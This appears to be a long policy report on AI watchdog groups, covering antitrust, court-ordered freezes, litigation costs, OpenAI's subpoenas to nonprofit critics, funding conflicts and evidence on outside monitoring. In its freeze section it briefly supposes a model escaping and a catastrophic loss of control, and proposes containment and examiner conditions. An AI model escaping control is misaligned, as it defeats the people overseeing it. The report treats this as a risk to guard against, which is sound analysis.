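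A court-ordered freeze would not bind foreign developers with no business in California. The Chinese newspaper China Daily made a related complaint about the American companies' own proposals to slow down, writing that a global framework "that excludes China is not quite global", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. A freeze would still remove some of the danger if the American models are the most capable, but its benefit would shrink as foreign developers caught up.

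Narrow orders lose less of their value when rivals aren't bound by them. If a court makes one company stop its AI from digitally undressing people in photographs, that protects the victims even if a rival abroad continues to do it.

### When rivals slow down together

The companies could avoid losing ground to each other by agreeing to slow down, but competition law restricts agreements between rivals. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay urging the industry to cooperate on slowing AI development. Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies in federal court in California, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). They argue that a deal to slow progress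 makes their subscriptions less valuable, and they want to represent paying subscribers nationwide.

The subscribers first have to prove an agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the US Supreme Court held that similar behaviour by rivals isn't enough by itself, and four executives who praise an idea in public may not have agreed to anything. If the subscribers do prove a deal, the companies can't defend it simply by saying that it made the public safer. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society had banned competitive bidding because it said low prices led to dangerous buildings. The Court rejected that defence because it amounted to arguing that competition itself was harmful.

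Amodei had anticipated the problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver covering some safety conversations. Altman said OpenAI didn't need to wait for one. The subscribers don't object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). The law generally protects companies that lobby together for a rule.

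A watchdog negotiating a settlement has to consider antitrust law. If a judge imposes a limit on five companies after a trial, the companies have not made an agreement with each other. But if all five sign a joint promise to slow down, subscribers could challenge it as a cartel, and a judge's approval would not necessarily protect it. The watchdog could settle with each company separately, but then the first to sign would fall behind the others. Joint promises about security tests or incident reports are safer because they restrict competition much less than a limit on how good a product can be.

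### Whether a judge could order a freeze

Supporters of a freeze argue that the lesser orders are too weak to address the danger. A published risk report doesn't stop a model from escaping, and an auditor can't certify a model as safe if nobody knows how to test for safety. Some of the best support for a freeze comes from Paul Christiano, who had recently joined OpenAI's board when he said in September that he saw a meaningful risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term. He added that the company was not on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level.

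Opponents reply that a judge lacks the staff to supervise AI research and the authority to decide how fast a country should develop it. The judge hears from five companies and four nonprofits, but not from a hospital that wants a better model or a defence ministry worried about China. Courts have overseen prisons and school systems for decades, however, and could make up for a lack of staff by appointing experts, as the Microsoft settlement did. In *Brown v. Plata* (2011), the US Supreme Court upheld an order for California to cut its prison population by tens of thousands. That order set a number that anyone could check, but there is no such number for whether a model is "more capable". A model can get better at biology and worse at chess, and a developer can make an old model more useful by giving it more computing time.

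The most instructive precedent is probably *Reserve Mining*, a case about a Minnesota company that was dumping waste rock containing asbestos-like fibres into Lake Superior, which supplied drinking water to nearby towns. In April 1974 a federal judge closed the plant, and an appeals court suspended the order within two days. The following year the appeals court agreed that the possible danger to health was serious enough to justify an order, even though nobody could show that the fibres in the water had made anyone ill. But it gave the company reasonable time to move its waste onto land and let the plant keep running meanwhile.

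A judge who took the nonprofits' evidence seriously could do the same. The order might let development continue but require each company to keep its most capable models off the internet during training, give notice before each new training run and admit an outside examiner who can report problems to the court. The companies could accept these terms if they can control their models as they claim. The terms might not be enough if Christiano is right, but they would be much more likely than a freeze to survive an appeal.

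## Funding, counter-attacks and the question of whom these groups represent

A group may have to pay lawyers for years to win even a modest court order. It may also have to defend itself, because a developer can respond to criticism with legal demands and questions about who funds its critics.

### What a case costs

A lawyer would cost LASST roughly $115 an hour, based on the salary in its job advert. The middle of the advertised range is $165,000, and another 25% for benefits, payroll taxes and office space brings the total to about $206,000 a year, spread over 1,800 working hours. An experienced lawyer at a commercial firm might charge $600 an hour. The hours in the table are assumptions, and a hard-fought case could take several times as many.

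| Work | Hours | Cost with a staff lawyer | Cost at a commercial rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| An amicus brief | 80 | $9,200 | $48,000 |
| A suit over refused records that the agency settles early | 100 | $11,500 | $60,000 |
| A suit against a developer that goes to trial | 8,000 | $920,000 | $4.8 million |

Expert witnesses could add hundreds of thousands of dollars to the cost of a trial. For comparison, in *Kitzmiller v. Dover* (2005), parents sued a Pennsylvania school board for promoting intelligent design in biology lessons, and the winning lawyers' fees and costs came to more than $2 million. That case took about a year, and lawyers suing an AI developer would have far more documents to read.

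Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, told Field (2025, *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*) that the group brought in less than $75,000 in 2024. One records suit at commercial rates would use up most of that sum. Even with salaried lawyers, the trial in the table would cost slightly more than the Tech Oversight Project's 2024 revenue.

### Getting someone else to pay

Many small groups depend on lawyers who work for free. But ethics rules generally stop a law firm from suing its own client without consent, even over an unrelated matter, and large technology companies hire many of the biggest firms. Law school clinics have fewer of these conflicts, though new students replace the old ones every few months.

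In the US, each side normally pays its own lawyers, whoever wins. California's private attorney general statute is an important exception for groups that sue under the UCL. It lets a judge make the loser pay the winner's legal fees if the winner enforced an important public right, significantly benefited the public or a large group of people, and took on costs out of proportion to its own financial stake. A watchdog that seeks only an injunction should meet the last condition easily, because it stands to gain no money.

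To set the fee award, the judge multiplies the reasonable hours by the market rate, even if the lawyers are on a nonprofit's payroll, and can increase the total to reflect the risk of losing. If a group's own lawyers spend 2,000 hours on a suit with a 40% chance of success, their time might cost the group $230,000. A win at $600 an hour would bring in $1.2 million, so the average return is $480,000, more than twice the cost. But the money comes years later, and 60% of the time the group gets nothing and probably owes some of the developer's court costs. A foundation that backs 20 such suits can absorb the losses, but a group with $300,000 in the bank may not survive one.

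A company can also change its conduct before the judge rules. In *Graham v. DaimlerChrysler* (2004), buyers sued over trucks marketed as able to tow 6,400 pounds that could tow only 2,000. The company offered to buy the trucks back, which left little to litigate. The California Supreme Court held that plaintiffs can still recover fees if their suit had merit and prompted the change, and if they had reasonably tried to settle before filing. Writing to the developer first and keeping a copy of the letter would therefore help a watchdog recover its fees. Federal courts mostly refuse fees in such cases, but Congress made an exception for FOIA suits.

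Litigation funders, who pay a plaintiff's costs in return for a share of the winnings, have no reason to back a UCL suit that can't produce damages. Donors can pay for one without expecting a return, usually in private, so a defendant has reason to ask who is funding a plaintiff. In 2016 the billionaire Peter Thiel admitted secretly spending about $10 million on lawsuits against Gawker, a website that had written about his private life. One of them, a privacy suit by the wrestler Hulk Hogan, led to a $140 million verdict that bankrupted the company.

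### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

A subpoena is a legal demand for documents or testimony, and either side in a US lawsuit can send one to people outside the case. In 2025 OpenAI used its dispute with Elon Musk to subpoena at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). They included Encode, the Midas Project, LASST, the San Francisco Foundation and the Future of Life Institute.

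Johnston was travelling on 19 August when his roommate texted him that a man was at their door with legal papers. OpenAI had prepared two 15-page subpoenas, one for the Midas Project and one for Johnston personally. It demanded the names of the group's funders, the dates and amounts of their funding, and all documents about OpenAI's governance and any change to its structure. The group had published a 50-page report on OpenAI that drew on confidential conversations with former employees, so full compliance would have exposed his sources.

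A sheriff's deputy brought a subpoena from OpenAI to the home of Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, at dinner time. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #15* reproduces its nine requests. Five concerned possible links to Musk, and some of these also covered Meta and the Future of Life Institute. A sixth concerned bids for OpenAI, including the one Musk had led. In the other three, which were not limited to these subjects, OpenAI sought a list of everyone who had ever given Encode money, everything Encode had about OpenAI's structure, and everything "concerning SB 53 or its potential impact on OpenAI". California's legislature was still debating SB 53 at the time.

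OpenAI's stated reason was that a competitor might be paying for the criticism. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, cited Encode's brief supporting Musk and wrote that OpenAI wanted to know whether the group was working with anyone who had a competing commercial interest. The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions* reports that Ann O'Leary, an OpenAI lawyer, said the company wanted to know whether the groups' backers held stakes in its rivals. Some of OpenAI's evidence was thin. OpenAI suspected the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity partly because the group's chair lived in a house owned by a company called Tesla Place. The elderly couple who owned the house said they had named the company after the street's old name.

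The groups denied taking Musk's money. Encode's lawyers objected to handing over the group's private communications, and Calvin said OpenAI never replied. Johnston said he would happily have answered a question about Musk. The San Francisco Foundation had told OpenAI months earlier that it had no relationship with Musk.

Kwon replied that lawyers routinely start by demanding "all" documents and then negotiate the request down. He also said the Midas Project was "suddenly newly formed" after Musk sued. Johnston answered that it was 19 months old, Landymore reported in *OpenAI Representatives Are Going to Critics' Houses With Threats and Demands*. That means it was founded close to Musk's first lawsuit in early 2024, but the dates don't show who funded the group.

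Some of the criticism came from inside OpenAI. Joshua Achiam, its head of mission alignment, wrote that the affair "doesn't seem great" and said he was possibly risking his whole career by speaking up. He warned colleagues against making the company "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one" (Goldman, 2025, *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law*).

The courts did not settle whether the groups had to comply. The nearest ruling came that August, in a dispute over what OpenAI could demand about Musk's bid. According to Malay Mail (2025), OpenAI's lawyers called their requests targeted and complained that Musk's side explained the lack of documents by saying the bidders had mostly talked. A magistrate judge, who handles disputes before trial, had earlier allowed some of this discovery but grew uneasy about its scope. *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy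 Offer, Meta's Role* (Koenig, 2025) reported that the judge blocked further discovery about the bid and any role Meta had in it for the time being. That October, Kwon wrote that discovery had closed with most of OpenAI's questions to Encode unanswered.

OpenAI was entitled to ask whether a rival was secretly paying for briefs against it. Even Mowshowitz, who harshly criticised the subpoenas, found no fault with the request about donations from Musk. The request about SB 53 is much harder to defend because Musk's lawsuit had nothing to do with that bill. If the bidders had left no written record, the obvious next step was to question them rather than a nonprofit with three employees.

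### Defending against a subpoena or a lawsuit

A group that receives a federal subpoena for documents can object in writing, normally within 14 days, rather than hand over everything requested. The other side must then ask a judge to enforce the demand, and the judge considers whether the documents are relevant enough to justify the burden of producing them.

Objecting can also save money. In *Legal Voice v. Stormans* (2013), an advocacy group had spent $20,000 obeying an order to produce documents for a case it wasn't part of. The Ninth Circuit called this a significant expense and held that the party demanding the documents had to pay enough of it that the rest was no longer significant. A group that complies without objecting can lose this protection. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field that OpenAI could have shown good faith by offering to pay the nonprofits' legal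 fees. Calvin estimated that free counsel saved Encode thousands or even tens of thousands of dollars.

The First Amendment also gives groups some privacy. In *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), the US Supreme Court refused to let Alabama obtain the names of the NAACP's members, who had faced threats and lost jobs when people learned of their membership. The Ninth Circuit applied this principle to lawsuits in *Perry v. Schwarzenegger* (2010), which concerned the internal messages of a campaign against same-sex marriage. A group must show that disclosure would probably discourage people from joining, donating or speaking frankly. The other side must then show that the material is highly relevant and not available elsewhere.

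*Perry* mainly protects discussions inside a campaign, so it might not have covered Calvin's emails to legislators. Irrelevance was a better objection to the request for those emails. Donor lists have stronger protection. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Supreme Court struck down a California rule that made charities report their biggest donors to the attorney general.

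A group that hands over material should ask the judge for a protective order limiting who can use it, because evidence from one case often ends up in another. In May 2026 a judge made OpenAI give copyright plaintiffs the testimony its founders provided in the Musk case, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Produce Testimony From Musk Case in Copyright Suits* (2026).

A company can also sue its critics. A suit that aims to silence someone is known as a SLAPP, short for strategic lawsuit against public participation. California's anti-SLAPP law lets the critic ask a judge to strike out claims based on speech about a public issue. Discovery normally stops while the judge considers the request. The company must show that it has a realistic chance of winning, and if it can't, it must pay the critic's legal fees.

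Musk's X Corp. sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate in 2023, after the group reported on hate speech on X. A federal judge in California dismissed the case eight months later, finding that X wanted to punish the group for what it had said. X also sued another critic, Media Matters, in Texas, where federal courts don't apply the state's anti-SLAPP law. The New York Times reported in 2025 that Media Matters had incurred about $15 million in legal bills from that suit and related disputes.

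Developers can use anti-SLAPP laws too. If a watchdog sues over misleading safety statements, the developer may argue that the statements are protected speech. California exempts suits brought solely in the public interest, but a plaintiff can lose the exemption by asking for something extra for itself, such as restitution.

Johnston looked for legal insurance only after the subpoena arrived, and every insurer he approached refused. At least one cited the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. A watchdog should buy media liability insurance before it publishes its first accusation. This insurance typically covers defamation claims, but the watchdog should check whether the policy covers subpoenas as well. These policies often cover only claims that arrive while they are in force, so letting one lapse can leave a watchdog uninsured against new claims about old reports.

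Good records make a subpoena cheaper to answer. A group can keep donor files, notes from sources and legal advice separate from its ordinary email, and delete old messages on a written schedule. It must stop deleting relevant messages as soon as it expects a lawsuit or receives a subpoena, because a judge may punish it for destroying evidence. Staff should assume that a developer's lawyers may read every message they write.

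### Where the money comes from

OpenAI's question about funding deserves an answer, even if it was wrong to demand one by subpoena. Much of the money for AI safety work comes from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, supplied most of the $7 billion it has given away across all its causes. In November 2025 it gave $36 million to Redwood Research, one of the two groups OpenAI later invited to study the Hugging Face attack (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). That is more than a thousand times the largest grant the Midas Project received in its early days.

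Coefficient has acknowledged that it holds a "concentrated share" of AI safety philanthropy and urged other funders to correct its blind spots. The obvious candidates are people whose wealth comes from AI companies, such as Anthropic's seven co-founders, who have all pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* put those pledges at $37.8 billion when the company was worth $380 billion. Anthropic's planned share sale could value it at $1.4 trillion, which would make the pledges worth about $140 billion if the co-founders' stakes were unchanged.

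Only some of that money would go to AI safety, and the pledges aren't legally binding. But a watchdog that expects grants from Anthropic's employees has an awkward incentive, because it would benefit when Anthropic's shares rise. Stan (2026) argued in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that independent scrutiny of frontier AI increasingly depends on the developers' valuations. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, has written that its employees could become a major source of donations for the nonprofits that might review its safety claims.

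Groups have different policies on money from AI companies and their staff. METR told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, and that it has turned down other gifts to protect its impartiality. The Midas Project has a similar rule and may also decline other gifts that could make it look compromised. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, accepts money from large AI labs. Transformer found that several other nonprofits had no published policy on gifts from labs' employees. Transformer's own position is delicate because, as it disclosed, Coefficient is its main funder.

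Donors can also shape a field by what they decline to fund. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient of refusing to support her group because Coefficient serves Anthropic's interests. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith that it is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". One refusal is weak evidence, because a funder can reject a proposal for many good reasons. It would be stronger evidence if no group that wanted to halt Anthropic's work could get money from donors with a stake in the company.

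OpenAI's own nonprofit could become an even bigger funder. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026) reports that it is the largest nonprofit in the United States and that other charities have doubts about its independence. A thousandth of its $130 billion would pay for hundreds of groups the size of the Midas Project, but few groups that took the money would be eager to sue OpenAI.

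### Speaking for people who never chose you

If a group published its accounts, readers could see who funds it but not what entitles it to speak for the public. Political theorists have studied that second question for decades, mostly without considering AI.

In *Diminished Democracy* (2003), the sociologist Theda Skocpol described how Americans had moved from joining associations to sending money to professional advocates. Older associations, such as the American Legion, had local branches where people of different classes met, argued and elected officers. From the 1960s, foundation grants and direct mail let a small staff in Washington campaign without such branches. Skocpol credited the newer groups with real achievements, but argued that they tend to follow the concerns of educated, well-off people and teach few citizens how to run an organisation. Most AI watchdogs closely fit her description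 of the newer groups. The NAACP's Mississippi organisation, whose members live near xAI's turbines, is much closer to the older model.

The lack of members matters more for some kinds of work than for others. A group doesn't need anyone's mandate to request government records. But OpenAI's critics had to choose between moving the charity's wealth elsewhere and keeping the charity in control of the company, which would benefit the public in different ways. A membership association could have put that choice to a vote.

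Jane Mansbridge, a political scientist, offered a more favourable way to think about such groups in *Rethinking Representation* (2003). She used "surrogate representation" to describe legislators speaking for people outside their own districts. Her example was Barney Frank, a gay congressman from Massachusetts who felt responsible to gay people across the country, even though they could not vote him out. Mansbridge argued that surrogate representation should be judged by whether the whole system gives conflicting interests a fair share of influence and includes the important perspectives, not by whether each citizen controls each surrogate.

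AI watchdogs do fairly well on that test, although Mansbridge was writing about legislators. Technology investors and AI firms had raised more than $100 million for one political fund, Leading the Future, by the time OpenAI was subpoenaing Encode, so a few small critics can hardly outweigh them. But Mansbridge also recognised that wealthy donors have far more say over surrogates than other people do. If those donors care mainly about catastrophe, a person who loses benefits because of a faulty algorithm may have no surrogate.

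Michael Saward, in *The Representative Claim* (2010), treated representation as a claim to stand for a group, which someone makes to an audience and others accept or reject. One of his examples is the singer Bono, who said he represented Africans who had no voice, while admitting that they hadn't asked him to. For Saward, such a claim gains legitimacy when the people it is about accept it and are free to reject it.

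Both sides of a 2026 dispute over a California ballot measure said they were protecting children, but parents had elected neither. In January, Common Sense Media (2026), a children's advocacy group, merged its proposed measure with a rival one from OpenAI, and both promoted the result as the strongest protection for young users in the country. In March, EPIC (2026) and other groups asked OpenAI to withdraw the measure, arguing that its protections were too narrow and that it would limit families' ability to sue.

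The Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition, which campaigned for the proposal, had a more serious problem. Its outreach didn't mention that OpenAI reportedly paid for all of it and had pledged $10 million to the cause, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Pledged $10 Million in Secret Funding*. Several organisations that lent their names didn't know about the funding. Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI Turns Out to Be Sneakily* quotes one nonprofit leader describing "a very grimy feeling" on finding out. In Saward's terms, the organisations' acceptance counted for little because they had been misled about who was making the claim.

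However, OpenAI (2026) had told the state in a January filing that the coalition was "sponsored by OpenAI". Ann O'Leary, the lawyer who had wanted to know who was funding OpenAI's critics, signed the filing. The disclosure was in lobbying records, which few child-safety groups search before they join a campaign.

### Seats in official processes

A group's right to speak for others matters more in some kinds of government consultation than in others. When a US federal agency proposes a rule, anyone can comment. The agency must answer the significant points but doesn't count comments as votes, so a three-person group with a good argument can matter more than a million identical emails. Claims of mass support are also easy to fake. New York's attorney general found that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments on a 2017 plan to repeal internet regulations were fake, including millions produced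 by a campaign funded by broadband companies.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI came out of a more selective process. Nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities and civil society took part from September 2024, while independent experts chaired the working groups and wrote the drafts. Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained that the leading developers had separate workshops with the chairs, which gave them better access than other participants.

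Advocacy groups had no veto over the code, so their lack of members was not a strong reason to exclude them. A small safety organisation might know more about testing models than a consumer federation with millions of members. But officials may treat the views of several groups with the same funder as independent. The Commission could reduce that risk by asking each nonprofit participant to name its largest donors, as many organisations already do in the EU's lobbying register.

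Officials decide who represents the public on advisory bodies. The AI Act requires its advisory forum to balance industry, small firms, academia and civil society, but the Commission appoints the members. In 2024 the US Department of Homeland Security put civil rights leaders on a 22-member AI safety board alongside the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent company. The next administration dismissed the members of the department's advisory committees within days of taking office. A group that depends on such a seat for its influence also has a reason to avoid offending the officials who can take it away.

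### The case against these groups

Critics of these groups can make a strong case without accusing anyone of bad faith. A foundation might sincerely believe that catastrophic AI is the world's most important problem, and fund a watchdog that complains about a developer, a law firm that sues the developer, an evaluator that tests its models and a publication that reports on the dispute. An official would see four organisations agreeing and take this as broad concern, even though they share a funder. If the foundation's money came from shares in a rival developer, the rival would profit when the complaint succeeded. And if the law firm settled for too little, the public couldn't replace its leaders.

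Coefficient funds both Redwood and Transformer. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which backs candidates who support AI safety regulation. Anthropic might benefit from rules that slow OpenAI. Berger has defended philanthropy as a home for "non-majoritarian" causes, meaning those with a strong ethical case that most voters wouldn't support. That is a respectable reason to fund a group, but a group funded on that basis can't claim to speak for the majority.

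Defenders of the groups have good replies to much of this criticism. Nobody elected the developers' executives either, and they have far more power over the technology. A group can publish its donors' names so that officials can discount its views if they see a conflict of interest. Anyone can check an accusation that rests on public documents, as the Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex did. In a lawsuit, a judge has to decide whether the developer broke the law, which doesn't depend on a donor's motives.

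These replies are more convincing about the accusations a group makes than about the priorities it chooses. A judge can throw out a bad case but will never see a better one that no donor would fund. Publishing donors' names doesn't get that case funded, although it lets people see which problems lack a funder. It could also expose a small donor who works at an AI company to retaliation. A sensible compromise is to name everyone who provides more than, say, 5% of a group's income and keep smaller donors' names private.

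### Tests to apply to any group

Whether a developer has breached SB 53 doesn't depend on who notices, so a group can do badly on some of these tests and still be right about the facts. The tests matter more when a group negotiates a settlement, helps write a rule or claims to speak for other people.

| Question | Where to look | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Who provides most of its money? | Its website, annual report and tax return; US charities don't have to name donors publicly | The Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition left OpenAI out of its outreach |
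| Could a funder profit if it succeeds? | Its gift policy, and large donors' shareholdings | METR refuses money from AI companies and their executives |
| Can an outsider check its accusations? | The original documents, in the version that applied at the time | The GPT-5.3-Codex complaint cited two public documents |
| Does it criticise more than one company? | Its past reports, especially on firms its donors have shares in | The Midas Project has challenged OpenAI, Google and xAI |
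| Have the people it speaks for agreed? | Named clients, membership votes or surveys, and any objections | Megan Garcia chose to sue and to settle |
| Who can remove its leaders? | Its bylaws and list of directors | NAACP members elect their local branch's officers |

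## Evidence on whether outside monitoring changes companies' behaviour

There is little direct evidence that outside monitors make AI developers behave more safely. The best evidence on outside monitoring comes from pollution control, where researchers can compare thousands of plants over many years. This evidence is an imperfect guide to AI because most polluters have to meet numerical limits, while AI developers have few. Several of the studies also measure the effects of disclosure laws or lawsuits rather than the work of watchdogs.

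### Making polluters publish

In 1986 Congress required US manufacturing plants to report their releases of listed toxic chemicals to a public database, the Toxics Release Inventory. The law set no limits on the releases. Even so, reported releases fell by more than 45% between 1988 and 1994, and many people credited the inventory.

Investors reacted to the inventory's first data, released in June 1989. Hamilton's event study, *Pollution as News* (1995), compared companies' share prices on the day of the release with what normal market movements would predict. It found that companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in stock value that day. Konar and Cohen (1997), in *Information as Regulation*, found that the companies whose shares fell most later cut their emissions by more than others in the same industry.

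Both studies used publicly traded companies that reported to the inventory, and both have a statistical weakness that Bui identified in *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions* (2005). All the companies' data came out on the same day, so any other news that day could have moved many of their shares together. Suppose there are 400 companies and their unexplained price movements have a correlation of only 0.02. The variance of the average movement is then about nine times (1 + 399 × 0.02) what a researcher would calculate by treating the companies as independent, so the margin of error should be about three times as wide. When Bui corrected for this in a sample of petroleum companies, the price falls were no longer statistically significant, though that doesn't refute the result for other industries.

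The drop in emissions is also hard to interpret. Nobody tracked toxic releases before 1987, so there is no earlier trend to compare it with, and the plants reported their own figures. Bui found that refineries had become cleaner largely as a side effect of ordinary limits on other air pollutants. If disclosure helped, it was most likely because state governments used the data to write stricter rules. In *Information as a Policy Instrument in Protecting the Environment* (2001), Cohen, who had co-written the study of share prices, acknowledged that researchers did not fully understand why disclosure had worked. He warned against assuming that other disclosure programmes would have the same effect.

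The evidence on drinking water is stronger because it includes a comparison group. Since 1999, US water suppliers have had to report violations of health standards to their customers every year. Suppliers serving at least 10,000 people must mail the report to each household, while smaller ones have easier options. *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"* (Bennear and Olmstead, 2008) covers 517 Massachusetts suppliers from 1990 to 2003. It estimates that, among suppliers that had to mail their reports, the rule cut total violations by 30% to 44% and the more severe health violations by 40% to 57%. The study's main weakness is that it covers one state, with few large suppliers.

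*Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?* (Baker, Bennear and Olmstead, 2022) repeated the exercise with 46,900 suppliers across the country. It matched suppliers that only just fell under a stricter disclosure rule with similar ones that didn't, and compared how each group's violations changed. For example, suppliers serving more than 500 people had to publish their reports. Their yearly violations fell by 0.023 per supplier, while those at matched smaller suppliers rose by about 0.016. The difference, 0.039, is about 31% of the larger suppliers' earlier average. After adjusting for other factors, the researchers estimated a reduction of about 33%, which lasted for at least the four years they could observe.

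Researchers disagree about the reason. In an earlier commentary, Bennear and Olmstead thought suppliers feared a political reaction from customers. But in the national study, Baker and colleagues found no difference between rich and poor areas or between Democratic and Republican ones, so they suspected that suppliers had simply improved their own processes. The national study's main weakness is its data. States failed to correctly report about a quarter of health violations to the federal government, and earlier research had found that some suppliers timed or chose their samples to avoid recording a violation. Some of the recorded improvement may therefore not be real.

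These results give some support to laws like SB 53 that require companies to disclose information. They are weaker evidence about what a watchdog adds, because the suppliers had to send out the reports whether or not anyone campaigned about them.

### Lawsuits and local watchdogs

*Private citizen suits and public enforcement* (Langpap and Shimshack, 2010) used detailed US environmental enforcement records to test whether officials do less when private groups sue polluters. Both private groups and officials go where pollution is worst, so the study separated the effect of the suits by using differences between courts that made private suits more or less likely. It found that private suits led officials to monitor more but to impose significantly fewer sanctions.

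This method works only if courts affect official enforcement solely through their effect on private suits. That is a strong assumption, because a court that discourages private plaintiffs may discourage government lawyers too. The study also counts only disputes that reached court, so it misses those that ended after a warning letter.

A fall in official sanctions would be more damaging under SB 53 than under the Clean Water Act. Private plaintiffs can ask a court for Clean Water Act penalties, which go to the US Treasury, but only the attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53. If he left a case to a watchdog, the watchdog could not seek them.

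Lawsuits can also affect a company through its investors. For *Impacts of climate litigation on firm value* (2024), Sato, Gostlow and colleagues built a database of 108 climate lawsuits against companies listed in the United States and Europe. They found that share returns for the largest fossil fuel producers, known as the Carbon Majors, fell by 0.57% after a filing and by 1.50% after an unfavourable decision. Cases with a new legal argument, or in a new jurisdiction, moved prices more. The 2023 working paper of the same title reported no statistically significant effect for any other kind of company.

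The main weakness here is that a lower share price isn't a change in conduct, since a company can lose 0.57% of its value and keep drilling as before. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *The Spillover Effects of Environmental Lawsuits on Industry Peers*, came closer to measuring conduct. They found that after high-profile environmental lawsuits, other companies in the defendant's industry released fewer chemicals than comparable companies elsewhere. But they chose prominent cases, and most lawsuits get far less attention.

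Local groups that monitor rivers are the closest match to AI watchdogs. In *Do Nonprofits Encourage Environmental Compliance?*, Grant and Grooms (2017) compared yearly records of inspections and violations at US industrial plants with the number of watershed groups nearby. More groups were associated with fewer severe violations and fewer government inspections. The researchers concluded that the groups influenced plants directly rather than by pressing regulators to act.

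Recorded violations can fall because there are fewer inspections, so it helps to measure the water itself. Grant and Langpap (2018), in *Private provision of public goods by environmental groups*, found that more watershed groups led to higher oxygen levels and more water fit for swimming and fishing.

It is harder to rule out that groups form in places that would have improved anyway. *Jurisdictional Failures and the Role of Nonprofits in Externality Regulation* (Grant and Langpap, 2026) addresses this by using local spending on unrelated charities, such as arts and sports groups, to predict how active water groups would be. The study looked at rivers just before they leave a state, where officials have little reason to protect the people downstream. Water quality there was 3.5% worse than further inside the state, and oversight of polluters was 38% worse. Nonprofits offset between 6% and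 40% of the shortfall, depending on the measure. The result depends on the assumption that local spending on unrelated charities is connected to water quality only through the activity of water groups.

This is fairly good evidence that small private groups can improve companies' conduct. But a river group can test a water sample against a legal limit, which an AI watchdog usually can't do.

### An early result from AI

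In the AI audit *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru ran a simple test on programs from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The programs made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men.

In *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini retested the programs of the three companies named in the first audit. All three had released new versions, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Raji and Buolamwini also tested programs from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named. Amazon's misclassified 31% of darker-skinned women, and Kairos's misclassified 23%.

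This is encouraging, but nobody had tested Amazon's and Kairos's programs at the time of the first audit, so they may have been improving too. The researchers also used the same set of faces both times, so a company could have tuned its program to faces like those. Most importantly, fixing the problem gave each company a better product to sell, while a developer that delays a model to finish a safety test gets no such reward.

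### Whether developers now publish more

Two regular indices grade leading AI developers. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores companies on 100 questions about what they disclose. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in May 2024, then fell to 40 in December 2025. Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power they used and the effects of their models after release.

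Part of that fall in scores comes from harder questions and from new entrants, such as xAI, which scored 14. But Meta was not a new entrant, and its score dropped from 60 to 31. IBM rose from 64 to 95, so a high score was still possible with the new questions. The researchers suggested that the big frontier companies want to avoid the embarrassment of a very low score but gain nothing from a high one. If so, rankings may improve the worst companies but have little effect on the rest.

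The 2024 edition has the clearest sign of direct influence. The researchers asked each company to complete a report on its own practices, and the companies disclosed new information on an average of about 17 questions. Some of that information was probably easy to disclose, but the result shows that asking companies directly can lead them to disclose more.

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index uses a panel of outside experts to grade companies on safety practices as well as disclosure. In December 2024 Anthropic got the best grade, a C, and OpenAI got a D+. A year later both got a C+. No company scored above a D for its plans to control AI that could threaten human existence. The institute campaigns against building superintelligence, and its criteria have changed between editions, so a small rise in a grade is weak evidence of safer conduct.

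By the end of 2025, developers were disclosing less about how they built their models, although more of them had published safety frameworks. Since January 2026, California law has required both frameworks and summaries of training data. If scores rise after that date, the increase could be due to the law rather than embarrassment over a low ranking, though groups such as Encode can claim some credit for the law.

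### Why AI cases resist measurement

The national water study compared tens of thousands of suppliers. Only about five companies lead frontier AI, which is too few for the same methods. Suppose a watchdog criticises two of the five, and both then improve more than any of the other three. Even if the criticism had no effect, this would happen by chance one time in ten, because there are ten ways to pick two companies from five. Researchers usually want that probability to be below one in twenty, which is impossible with only five companies, whichever ones the watchdog criticises.

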